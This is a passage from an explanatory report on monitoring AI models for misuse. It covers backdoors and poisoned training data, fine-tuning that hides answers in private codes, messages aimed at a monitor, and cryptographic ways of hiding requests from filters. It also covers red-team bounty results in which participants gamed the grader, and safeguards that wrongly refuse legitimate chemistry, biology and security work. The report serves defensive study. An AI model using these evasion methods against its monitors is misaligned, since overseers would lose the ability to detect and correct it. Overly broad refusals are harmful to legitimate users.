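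Sun and colleagues conclude that providers need to link accounts reliably, make new accounts costly to create, or control how people use the answers. Identity checks and fees would also burden honest users, some of whom have good reasons to stay anonymous.

Even perfect identity checks at one company wouldn't cover the parts an attacker requests from another. OpenAI introduced a policy similar to Anthropic's in August 2026, according to the technology news site The Stack, but an attacker could still send some parts to Claude, some to ChatGPT, and the rest to an open model on a private computer, which no provider monitors. Anthropic and OpenAI would have to compare user records to connect the requests sent to Claude and ChatGPT. Customers who objected to one company storing their conversations for 30 days would probably object to that too.

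## What monitors can detect when the model itself is subverted

In most of the attacks described so far, attackers could choose what they sent to the guarded model but couldn't change the model itself. Some attackers can also hide instructions in a web page that the model will read, fine-tune it through a provider's own service, or slip text into its training data before release. A model is subverted when such attackers have turned its behaviour against its provider.

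Subverting a model can remove conditions that monitoring depends on. An output monitor must be able to read the answer, and it works best if the answer contains no text aimed at the monitor. A model that checks its own answers must be fit to judge them. A probe needs the model's activations to mean what they meant when developers trained the probe.

### Four degrees of subversion

| What has happened to the bakery's chatbot | What fails first |
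|---|---|
| A role-play has misled it for one conversation | It is no longer fit to check its own answer |
| It follows instructions hidden in a supplier's document | Its answer may contain text aimed at the monitor |
| A business customer has fine-tuned it | Its answer may be in a code whose key isn't in the conversation |
| Somebody has poisoned its training data | Its activations may have a new meaning in situations the provider doesn't know about |

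A jailbreak doesn't change the model's weights. But if the provider asks the chatbot to check its answer in the same conversation, the role-play that led it to give a dangerous recipe can also lead it to approve that answer. Giving the answer to a fresh copy of the model removes most of the misleading text. A separate output monitor doesn't depend on the chatbot's judgement.

Injected instructions can make the guarded model include messages to the monitor in its answer. Wang, Hughes and colleagues used an attack of this kind to defeat GPT-4o, one of five existing classifiers they tested. The other four would have had to refuse between 31% and 65% of harmless instructions to stop it. GPT-4o had been the strongest of the five against most other attacks, and the researchers conclude that greater ability creates new weaknesses. One classifier is little evidence for a trend, but a model that is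 better at following instructions may also be better at following an attacker's. The instructions in this attack came from the user instead of a document, which makes no difference to a monitor that reads only the answer.

A customer who fine-tunes the model can do more damage because fine-tuning changes the weights. The customer could train the chatbot on a private code and never mention it in conversation, so an exchange monitor would no longer receive the key to the code. Davies, Winsor and colleagues found in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025) that monitors which judge training examples or conversations one at a time are fundamentally limited against attackers who can fine-tune the model.

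Much fine-tuning has the simpler effect of making the model refuse less. This can happen by accident. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), three open models gave harmful answers substantially more often after training on an ordinary collection of instructions, without any jailbreak. Their answers were still in plain language, so an output monitor could read them as before, but it would have more to catch. In the bakery example from the first section, 12 of 100 attempts succeeded. If fine-tuning removed all the refusals and the monitor's recall stayed at 60%, 40 attempts would succeed.

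Changing a model's weights also changes its activations. The two-activation probe described earlier gave the secret cardamom a score of 0.88. If fine-tuning lowered the activation for confidential matters from 1 to 0.2, the score would fall to 0.23, even if the chatbot wrote the same words. How often this happens probably depends on the purpose of the fine-tuning. *DataShield* (2026) studied fine-tuning on harmless data and found that the tuned models could still recognise harmful prompts and had only become more compliant. A probe might survive that kind of change, but it is probably less likely to survive training deliberately designed to defeat it.

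Poisoned training data can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular name. The provider can retrain a probe after fine-tuning it knows about, but it can't collect activations that only an unknown trigger produces. If it built its monitor from the same poisoned model, the trigger might affect the monitor too. The attacker may need little poisoned text. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which about 250 poisoned documents produced a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much clean data the models also trained on.

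### The limit for any detector

No monitor can separate harmful answers from harmless ones better than the answers themselves differ. Let $P(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ among harmful answers and $Q(y)$ its probability among harmless ones. If a monitor flags the answers in a set $A$, its recall is the sum of $P(y)$ over $A$, and its false-positive rate is the sum of $Q(y)$ over $A$. Therefore

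$$\text{recall} - \text{false-positive rate} = \sum_{y \in A} \big(P(y) - Q(y)\big) \le \sum_{y:\,P(y) > Q(y)} \big(P(y) - Q(y)\big) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|.$$

The inequality holds because the difference is largest when the monitor flags exactly those answers that are more common among harmful answers than harmless ones. The last step holds because $P$ and $Q$ both add up to 1, so the total amount by which $P$ exceeds $Q$ on some answers equals the total amount by which it falls short on the others. The expression on the right is the total variation distance, which is 0 if harmful and harmless answers have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. A monitor that sometimes decides at random can't exceed this limit either, because its results are an average of the results of deterministic monitors.

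Suppose a customer has fine-tuned the bakery's chatbot to hide the secret recipe so well that a monitor can detect only the form of an answer.

| Form of the answer | Share of harmless answers | Share of harmful answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short recipe | 40% | 25% | −15 points |
| Long recipe | 30% | 25% | −5 points |
| Story | 20% | 25% | +5 points |
| Poem | 10% | 25% | +15 points |

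The total variation distance is 0.20. A monitor that flags all stories and poems reaches the limit, with a recall of 50% and a false-positive rate of 30%, but no provider would accept so many false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the limit would allow a recall of 20.1%, but the monitor can achieve at most 0.25%, by flagging one poem in 100. Its recall can't exceed 2.5 times the false-positive rate because even poems, the most suspicious form, are only 2.5 times as common among harmful answers as among harmless ones.

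The distance depends on what the monitor reads. If all four exchanges in Anna and Ben's table are equally common, "Fold in Thursday" appears as often among leaks as among harmless answers. The distance is therefore 0 for an output monitor but 1 for an exchange monitor, which also reads the lists. When the code comes from fine-tuning, there is no list to read, and reading the request along with the answer may not increase the distance.

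Reading more answers to the same user can help. If one answer gives a distance of $d$, then $n$ independent answers give a distance of at most $1 - (1-d)^n$. For $d = 0.20$ and ten answers, this upper bound is 0.89. If $d = 0$, the distance stays at 0 however many answers the provider collects.

### Hiding a message in ordinary text

A monitor can also fall far short of the limit because finding the difference takes too much computation. Ball and colleagues prove four theorems about this problem, two of which were outlined earlier. Three concern filters that read prompts, and the fourth concerns filters that read the answer together with the prompt.

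| Setting | Filters that fail | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt contains a time-lock puzzle | Any filter much faster than the model | Nobody can greatly speed up repeated squaring modulo an RSA number |
| The attacker and the model share a secret key | Any efficient filter, even one slower than the model | One-way functions exist |
| The model has a public key, which the filter also knows | Any efficient filter, even one slower than the model | Public-key encryption exists |
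| Neither the model nor the filter can compute which answers are harmful | Any efficient filter, even one slower than the model | The same as for the first setting |

"Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. An RSA number is the product of two large secret primes and is hard to factor.

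The proofs share the idea of replacing random digits with an encrypted message. A program that writes text with a language model needs random digits to choose between possible next words. If "cake" and "tart" are equally likely at some point, a 0 might select "cake" and a 1 "tart". Well-encrypted messages look random, so the resulting text looks like any other text from the same program. Somebody who knows the word probabilities can work backwards to the digits, but learns nothing from them unless they can decrypt them. The method requires innocent prompts to be varied enough to leave room for the message.

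With a shared key, only the attacker and the model can decrypt the message. If the key is random, as long as the message and used only once, the encrypted digits are exactly as random as any others. For anyone without the key, the total variation distance between innocent and malicious prompts is then 0, apart from rounding errors, so even a filter with unlimited computing power can't tell them apart. This version needs no cryptographic assumption, but it covers only a single prompt. With a public key, the attacker doesn't have to meet the model's creator in secret, because anyone can use the published key to encrypt a request.

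The time-lock version requires no key at all. The creator picks two primes $p$ and $q$, multiplies them to get $n$, and chooses a starting number $r$ and a number of squarings $t$. The solution is

$$s = r^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

and the creator uses it to encrypt the request. Take $n = 33$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$. Somebody who knows only these numbers has to square 2 ten times, keeping the remainder after division by 33 each time, and gets 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4 and finally 16. The creator knows that $33 = 3 \cdot 11$ and can first reduce the exponent to $2^{10} \bmod (2 \cdot 10) = 4$, which gives $2^4 = 16$ almost immediately. Real puzzles use enormous numbers and far more squarings, and extra processors don't help because each squaring needs the result of the last.

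In this case, the model itself separates malicious prompts from innocent ones almost perfectly, so the total variation distance between them is close to 1. A fast filter misses the difference only because it doesn't run long enough to find it.

Ball and colleagues apply the same construction to the model's answers. They start with a harmless model and build a second one whose answers look the same but contain encrypted messages inside puzzles. They define an answer as harmful if the message in its puzzle is harmful. The puzzles are too hard for the model or the filter to solve, so the harm becomes apparent only through events in the world. Their realistic example of harm that is hard to foresee is a complex business plan that subtly leads a company to exclude certain clients.

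This result applies less strongly to misuse, because the person asking for help has to be able to use the answer. A rival baker can't use a recipe hidden in a puzzle that nobody can solve. According to the paper, the puzzles could be easier, but the proof would then cover only filters that run too quickly to solve them.

A provider could also have a filter rewrite suspicious prompts instead of blocking them. Ball and colleagues prove that this can fail too if a watermark (a hidden statistical mark in text) survives the filter's edits. They acknowledge that no existing watermark is fully guaranteed to do so.

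### Why a contrived model is enough for the proofs

Ball and colleagues want to refute the claim that every model has an efficient filter, so they need only one counterexample, and it can be artificial. They use an ordinary model with an added step that looks for a hidden request. If the step finds one, the model answers it. Otherwise, it answers the visible prompt as usual. The model behaves normally on almost all innocent prompts, so a developer who tested it with ordinary questions would be unlikely to notice anything wrong.

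The theorems don't show that existing chatbots contain such a step. An ordinary chatbot has no reason to search a question about sponge cake for an encrypted request, and if a user asked it to, an input monitor could detect the instruction. Somebody would have to build the step into the model, so the construction describes a backdoor better than a jailbreak. Ball and colleagues argue that contrived weaknesses can still become real ones, as when thieves stole more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016 through a flaw that had once seemed purely theoretical. The example is a good reason to take the theorems seriously, but we can't infer from it how likely such an attack is.

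The three theorems about prompts also barely limit what output monitors can detect. When the contrived model finds a hidden request for the recipe, it writes nearly the same answer that the ordinary model would give to an open request, so the answer is no harder for an output monitor to catch.

The filters in these theorems can query the model but can't inspect its weights or activations. The proofs show that such filters can't guarantee safety for every possible model, which is a narrower claim than the researchers' conclusion that filters outside a model can't make it safe. A monitor with access to the activations might find the request after the model had decrypted it, but the proofs don't show that it would.

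### The cryptographic discoveries of late 2026

The assumption about RSA numbers looks less safe than it did when Ball and colleagues wrote their paper. On 2 December 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use, but said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The details are still secret. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

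If the discoveries include a fast way to factor RSA numbers, a filter could find $p$ and $q$ and use the puzzle creator's shortcut. The proofs for the time-lock prompts and for the answers would then fail. Good filters still might not exist for every model, because other puzzles might replace the RSA-based ones. *Quantum Time-Lock Puzzles in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (2026) describes alternatives, including some based on lattices, a kind of mathematical grid. Ball and colleagues leave open whether their proof works with these, since the proof needs puzzles that look random.

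Anthropic published new findings about lattice cryptography at the end of November. *Anthropic research raises questions about security of post-quantum encryption* (Dille and DiMolfetta, 2026) describes them as theoretical and no threat to current systems, but a proof based on lattice puzzles would still need to take them into account.

Neither theorem depends on RSA. The shared-key theorem needs only one-way functions, and its single-prompt version needs no assumption. The public-key theorem can use any secure public-key encryption. So even if RSA were completely broken, the result for the case that most resembles a backdoor would still hold. Breaking RSA would also make no practical difference to monitors for today's chatbots, which don't receive prompts containing time-lock puzzles.

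### Training data that passes screening

Providers can try to prevent subversion by screening training data, whether customers upload it or the providers collect it themselves. For example, Davies and colleagues describe how OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejects a dataset if too many of its examples violate the company's policies. Three results from October and November 2026 suggest that screening the content of examples isn't enough.

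The first, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), had a Claude model write training data to make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it would behave in ways its developers didn't intend. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. The test deliberately favoured the attacker, and screening is only one of several defences that Anthropic uses. But the result shows that data can pass a monitor and still have a harmful effect.

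*High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) reports that Llama Guard flagged 87 of 100 plainly harmful training examples, but only 7 of 100 harmful examples that the researchers had optimised. A better classifier would probably catch more of the optimised examples.

Clarke and colleagues found that some training examples teach a model a behavior only when mixed with other examples, a problem that a better classifier for single examples wouldn't solve. They had a small open model, Qwen3-8B, write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael while under instructions to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model trained on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists, written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of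 the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

The clean lists had activated the backdoor. The researchers suggest that this happens because of what the model learns to associate with the German tendency. In the first dataset, number lists and the name Michael always occur together, and the model mostly associates the tendency with the lists, which don't come up in later conversations. The clean lists rule out this association, so the model associates the tendency with the name instead.

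The effect was smaller for harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues used examples in which a model cheats on its tasks, each with an unusual instruction that only asked it to pass the grading. A model trained on these examples alone gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, up from 4.3% before training. When four-fifths of the examples were clean, the rate rose to 15.7% under that instruction but stayed at about 4.5% under a normal one. The language-model experiments used two small models and data made for the purpose. The researchers haven't tested full fine-tuning of larger models or a model's original training. Clean data on unrelated subjects usually had little or no effect.

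Even so, a provider can't always establish that a dataset is safe by examining it in isolation. A test model trained only on Michael's lists would pass every test. Screening data has much the same weakness as judging requests, because the data's effect also depends on the model and everything else it learns from.

Accidental damage is also hard to screen for. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that small models lost much of their tendency to refuse after training on entirely harmless examples, and concludes that checking content is unlikely to detect this in advance.

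### Independent monitors and checks on the tuned model

The provider's first protection is a monitor that doesn't share the guarded model's weaknesses. A customer who can fine-tune the chatbot shouldn't be able to change the monitor, and a monitor built from a different model, with different training data, is less likely to contain the same backdoor. The monitor should also judge the answer without following any instructions in it, which is the purpose of the random tags and strict format in the transcript classifier of Wang, Hughes and colleagues.

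Activation probes are harder to make independent because they use the activations of the model that the attacker has changed. The provider can retrain the probe for every tuned version, which requires new examples of that version's activations. Or it can run the conversation through an unaltered model and apply the probe to that model. The probe then receives the kind of activations it was trained on, but the unaltered model hasn't been trained on any private code that the tuned one has learned.

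Before fine-tuning, the provider can measure what the data would do to the model as well as what it contains. *DataShield* estimates how far each example would push the model towards complying with requests, and removes those that would push it furthest. The survey of fine-tuning security recommends watching training for signs of excessive overfitting. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that reveal where data came from, such as distinctive templates, before mixing data from several sources. They haven't tested this, but when they removed all the names from the number lists, the backdoor disappeared.

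*Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) recommends that providers test a model's behaviour directly after fine-tuning. These tests can easily detect a general loss of refusals. If the bakery's chatbot refused 70 of 100 test attempts before a customer tuned it and refuses 20 afterwards, the bakery can detect the loss without knowing which examples caused it.

A backdoor is much harder to find. If its trigger appears in one of every 100,000 ordinary prompts, a test with 10,000 such prompts has only about a 10% chance of including it. Testers can improve their chances by using prompts that resemble the training data. In the experiment on cheating, an instruction that only resembled the original produced misaligned answers about 10% of the time, compared with 5% before training. Auditors at Anthropic have exposed models trained to commit overt sabotage, but left subtler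 sabotage to future work.

An output monitor can stop a recipe written in plain words without finding the backdoor's trigger, because it reads the answer whenever somebody uses the backdoor.

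## Delay, computing cost and wrongly blocked requests

The timing of the monitor's checks determines how long users wait and how much of an answer they can read before the monitor flags it. Suppose the bakery's chatbot writes 50 tokens a second, a typical answer has 600 tokens, a sentence has 25, and each check takes 0.3 seconds.

| When the monitor checks | Wait for the first word | What the user may have read before a flag |
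|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.3 seconds or less | Nothing |
| During the answer, with every token shown at once | None | Everything up to the flag |
| During the answer, with one sentence held back | 0.8 seconds | Sentences that passed the check |
| After the answer, with all of it held back | 12.3 seconds | Nothing |
| After the answer, with every token shown at once | None | The whole answer |

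Cunningham, Peng and colleagues point out that a small classifier can check the request in parallel with the guarded model, so it need not delay the first token.

Wang and colleagues measured the delay for several monitors. The same classifier always added more delay when it ran after the model than when it ran before. Some monitors that ran before the model shortened the response time on attacks, because blocking a request ends the exchange early. Most monitors added no more than about half a second to the total response time for ordinary requests. However, a user who is used to reading the answer as it is generated would notice a much longer delay if the provider held back the whole answer for checking.

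### Holding back one sentence

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that works as described in the third row of the table. While the guarded model writes a sentence, the monitor checks the one before it, and the user receives only sentences that have passed. As long as checking a sentence takes less time than writing one, the only extra wait is at the start. Across five benchmarks, the monitor caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences and wrongly stopped 7.41% of safe ones. A provider couldn't accept that many false alarms on ordinary traffic, but the rate should be lower there because safety benchmarks contain many sensitive questions.

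Checking unfinished text causes additional false alarms. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 91.8% on the complete answers in one of these benchmarks, but when it checked the same answers sentence by sentence, it flagged 59.4% of the safe ones at some point. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes these false alarms to the missing later text, which can also cause a monitor to overlook jailbreaks.

The monitor in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) estimates how harmful an answer's likely continuations are, so it can stop the answer before anything harmful appears, though stopping earlier means deciding on less evidence. It caught more unsafe answers in time than a comparable monitor that looked for the point where harm begins.

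### What leaks before the stop

In 117 of 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the model produced readable harmful text before Sharma and colleagues' streaming classifier stopped the answer. To find these cases, the researchers took the answers that only the output classifier had blocked and cut each one at the token where the classifier's score first crossed the threshold. A language model then compared the remaining text with an unrestricted model's answer.

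The system blocked 96.7% of the attempts and let 330 answers through completely. Leaks occurred in 1.17% of the attempts, and counting them as failures adds about a third to those 330. The 1.17% is a share of all attempts, including those that the input classifier stopped, which couldn't leak anything, so the rate must be higher among attacks that only the output classifier stopped. The attempts were also fixed in advance, whereas an attacker who knew about the streaming could try to get the most useful part of the answer first.

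A good classifier isn't enough if the software around it fails. The software fault mentioned earlier sent testers up to 128 more tokens after a flag, which is about 100 words, or a fifth of an average answer in the traffic sample described next. Holding back a sentence would have prevented some ordinary leaks, but it wouldn't help if the software kept sending text after the monitor flagged the answer.

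### Reading the request costs more

In real traffic, checking answers often takes less computing than checking requests. A question is usually shorter than its answer, but the input also includes everything else the model has to read, such as earlier messages and pasted documents. Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai and found an average of 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. A classifier that reads the input therefore processes, on average, about 32 times as many tokens as one that reads only the answer.

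The researchers estimated costs from API prices. Let the guarded model cost $3 per million tokens it reads and $15 per million it writes, and let a smaller classifier cost $0.80 per million tokens it reads, which were roughly Anthropic's list prices at the time. The overhead of checking both sides is then

$$\frac{0.80 \times (19{,}323 + 607)}{3 \times 19{,}323 + 15 \times 607} \approx 24\%.$$

The guarded model costs about 6.7 cents per exchange, the input classifier 1.5 cents, and the output classifier 0.05 cents. Together, the two classifiers add about 23% to the cost, close to the 23.7% that the researchers reported. The output classifier alone would have added less than 1%, while using the guarded model itself to check both requests and answers would have added about 89%.

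An input monitor can save the cost of generating an answer, but at these prices that saves less than a cent per exchange, and only on the few requests it blocks. The comparison would be different for a bakery chatbot that gets one-line questions and gives long answers. The estimate also assumes that the output classifier reads each finished answer once. Checking an answer as it is generated can cost more, and caching can make long requests cheaper to read.

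The exchange classifier of Cunningham and colleagues added 50% to the computation needed for monitoring, not to the computation needed for the whole service. If monitoring had added 24% to the service's computation before, it would now add 36%.

### Cheap checks first

A provider can reduce the cost by sending only suspicious exchanges to the expensive classifier. If the cheap monitor costs $C_1$ per exchange, the expensive one costs $C_2$, and a fraction $f$ of traffic goes on to the expensive one, the average cost is

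$$C = C_1 + f\,C_2.$$

In Anthropic's first cascade, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the second-stage one and passed on about 10% of traffic. With the second stage's compute set to $C_2 = 1$, the average is $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. Reducing the second stage's compute would therefore lower the average only slightly.

Replacing the lightweight classifier with an activation probe removes most of the remaining computation, because the guarded model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. The probe in their final system sent 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, so average computation fell to about 0.055, an eighth of the earlier cascade's.

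| System | Cost of monitoring | Traffic passed on for a second check | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | – | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | – | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | about 10% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 5.5% | 0.050% |

The final system uses about one-fortieth of the computation that the exchange classifier needs, and only part of that reduction comes from cascading. Updating the larger classifier and its software cut its computation to a third before the researchers added any earlier screening stage. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final system would add about 1% to the computation needed to serve Claude Opus 4. With so little added, computation is no longer a good reason to avoid reading answers, at least for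 a provider that can train a probe on its own model.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues describe a weakness of cascades. The second classifier, which uses more compute, receives only the exchanges that the first monitor flags, so an attacker only has to fool the first monitor. If that monitor forwards 90% of harmful exchanges, the whole system can't catch more than 90%, however good the second classifier is. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's biology safeguards first make a simpler check, whether the content is about biology at all. A monitor that checks only the subject may be harder to fool than one that checks for harm, but it also forwards more harmless work by biologists.

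### From 44% to 0.05%

The prototype that Sharma and colleagues gave to red-teamers would have refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Their later system, focused on chemical weapons, added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The final system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a December 2025 shadow deployment, in which the monitor scored real traffic without affecting users.

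These numbers show real progress, but they aren't directly comparable because the prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the 0.38% figure is for chemical weapons alone. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to the prototype's rules, it refused about 1.74% of traffic, so much of the remaining drop to 0.38% probably came from the narrower scope. The 0.38% is also a rough estimate, based on 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000.

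Anthropic describes the change in refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the table suggests a smaller improvement. The researchers' own version of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the final system refused about a third less. The final system refused slightly more than the exchange classifier and the earlier cascade did. The probe greatly reduced the computing needed for monitoring, but there is no sign that it reduced refusals.

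### Five thousand false flags

Even a false-positive rate of 0.05% produces mostly false flags when misuse is rare. Suppose 100 of 10 million exchanges are harmful, and a monitor has a recall of 95%. It flags 95 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 harmless ones. If $\pi$ is the share of exchanges that are harmful, $r$ the recall and $q$ the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

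$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + q(1-\pi)} = \frac{0.95 \times 0.00001}{0.95 \times 0.00001 + 0.0005 \times 0.99999} \approx 1.9\%.$$

Raising recall to 100% would add only five correct flags. The provider would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.001% for half of the flags to be correct.

A second check makes the problem manageable but does not solve it. Suppose a probe sends 5.5% of harmless exchanges and 98 of the 100 harmful ones to a text classifier, which makes the final decision.

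| | Harmful exchanges | Harmless exchanges | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Passed on by the probe | 98 | about 550,000 | 0.02% |
| Blocked after the second check | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |

If the provider blocked everything the probe flagged, it would refuse 550,000 harmless requests. Adding the second check lets the provider answer 99% of those requests, but it misses three more harmful exchanges. The provider still blocks about 53 harmless exchanges for every harmful one. That may be justified if the harmful one would have helped someone build a weapon that could kill thousands of people, but it may be unjustified for most lesser harms.

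The provider could add human reviewers, who would need about 425 hours to read all the flagged exchanges at five minutes each. If they cleared 98% of the false flags and kept 90 of the true ones, almost half of the remaining flags would be correct. But the falsely flagged exchanges are probably harder to judge than average, because both monitors have already misjudged them. If the reviewers cleared only 80% of them, 1,000 false flags would remain, and only 8% of all remaining flags would be correct. Reviewers are also too slow to decide whether a waiting user gets an answer, so they are more useful for deciding whether to close an account.

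### Who gets the false flags

False flags are more common in some subjects than in others. The system that raised the overall refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points blocked an extra 3.4% of harmless conversations about chemistry. If the flags were independent, someone who had 20 such conversations would have about a 50% chance of at least one false flag. On very difficult chemistry questions, the false-positive rate was 26%, compared with 1.5% on easier ones. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the classifier wasn't good enough at chemistry.

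Biologists had a similar experience in 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a deliberately broad biology classifier so that people could use the model while the company worked on a narrower one. Blocked requests went to a weaker model, which is better for the user than a refusal but of little help to someone who needs the stronger model. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it, which cut false refusals by about 85%, according to *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards to Reduce False Refusals*. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional researchers and drug developers gained much less than students did, as The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* explains.

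Security researchers also have the problem that their ordinary work looks like an attack. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that once something in a conversation had triggered Claude's safeguards, they could reject even a simple follow-up message, so researchers had to start again. This is a disadvantage of judging the whole conversation, since one false alarm can affect every later answer. SC Media reported that users filed over 30 complaints in the same month about wrongly flagged work in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This number doesn't measure the false-positive rate, because most users whose work is wrongly flagged probably don't report it.

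Users can't report a false flag if they don't know about it. Anthropic at first hid one of Fable 5's safeguards, which covered requests about developing advanced AI models. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said hidden safeguards could be narrower and cause fewer false positives, because visible ones must withstand probing. It then apologised and made the safeguard visible. It also told Fortune (2026) that users might get more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

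Providers can reduce the burden on professionals by checking who they are. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives verified security professionals access with fewer interruptions, although Anthropic expects to mistakenly reject some eligible applicants and to keep blocking some legitimate work by those it approves. OpenAI describes a similar programme in *Cyber Safety* but acknowledges that it won't suit everyone. In most cases, OpenAI plans to judge individual requests instead of whole accounts.

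It can also be hard to tell which flags are false. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had stopped several scientists from using Claude for research that could help with biological weapons. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026), the company couldn't determine whether the research was legitimate.

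## What red-teaming and deployment have shown

In real traffic, a provider can count only the requests that its monitors block. To estimate how much misuse the monitors miss, developers pay red-teamers to attack their systems and learn from failed attempts. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic.

### The first bounty programme

Sharma and colleagues ran the first programme with HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws. They invited 405 of the 800 applicants, and 183 took an active part, which meant sending at least 15 queries and being blocked by the classifiers at least three times. Participants received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had two months to find one strategy that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer all ten, and could earn up to $15,000 per report. They knew that one classifier screened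 the input and another screened the output.

The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours on this, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's abstract cautiously uses the low end of that range, "over 3,000 hours". Even so, the estimate may be too high, because the researchers calibrated it with participants' self-reported hours.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers. Nine contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required about as much detail as the unrestricted model's answers, no report contained more than five, and the best participant got six by combining several reports.

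The researchers conclude that nobody found a universal jailbreak, which is correct by their definition. However, Anthropic's later standard for a high-risk vulnerability is more than five of eight questions, about the same proportion as more than six of ten. Nine reports from the first programme would roughly meet that standard, although some of them may describe the same weakness.

Many of the best reports exploited the grading, which used a checklist for each question, rather than defeating the classifiers. Suppose a customer asks the bakery's chatbot for a long, technical description of spiced cakes in general. The answer mentions butter, eggs, cardamom and rosewater among 40 other ingredients, so it matches most items on a checklist for the secret recipe, but the customer still doesn't know which ingredients are in the secret cake. Participants succeeded mainly in this way, by asking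 a milder question or getting very long answers. None of the successful reports used well-known jailbreaks that keep the harmful request explicit.

This makes the nine reports less worrying than their scores suggest. But it also means participants spent some of their time on the grader, so the classifiers received less than 4,720 hours of serious testing.

Several other features of the programme make the result hard to generalise. The total payout of $95,000 comes to about $20 per estimated hour, and participants got paid once an answer had half the detail, so they had little reason to look for anything better. For most of the programme, though, they could resubmit after learning which of their answers had passed, which a real attacker wouldn't be told. The choice of questions also mattered, since there were only four reports with an answer to the hardest question but more than 30 with an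 answer to the easiest. The programme also tested the prototype, which no company could have sold because it refused about 44% of traffic.

### From unanswered questions to real harm

Sharma and colleagues also estimated how much their classifiers would hinder someone who needs the model's help with a long project. They assume that every step of the project must succeed. A step succeeds 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. They take the best red-teamer's results as a guide and assume that an attacker gets a full answer to 60% of the steps and half an answer to the rest. The chance of completing a step is then

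$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.50 = 0.77,$$

compared with 0.95 for someone with an unrestricted model. For a project with 50 steps, the chance of success is smaller by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.77}\right)^{50} \approx 36{,}000.$$

The researchers' simulation gave a factor of about 100,000. They call the model illustrative, and small changes to it have large effects. With ten steps instead of 50, the factor is only 8. In the model, the attacker also gets only one try at each step. If the attacker could try every step twice, and the two tries were independent, the chances of success per step would rise to 0.947 and 0.9975, and the factor for 50 steps would fall from 36,000 to about 13. Second tries aren't fully independent, because somebody with wrong instructions may fail the same way again. But real projects allow some retries, so the classifiers probably reduce the danger by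 much less than in the simulation.

### The public demonstration

In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week. This time there were eight questions, all about chemical weapons, and participants had to pass them one level at a time. According to Anthropic's announcement, 13,960 people tried. The company bases its main figures on the 339 who passed at least one level, who together had over 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours.

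Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. A second attack was borderline, because it needed substantial changes for some questions and the participant had to supply parts of the last answer. The other two didn't count as universal under the contest rules. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

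The first programme had run for two months without such a result. The difference may be due to the larger crowd, the narrower subject, or a change in the classifiers, but the two events differed in too many ways to tell which. Prizes may also have helped, since Anthropic announced them only on the third day.

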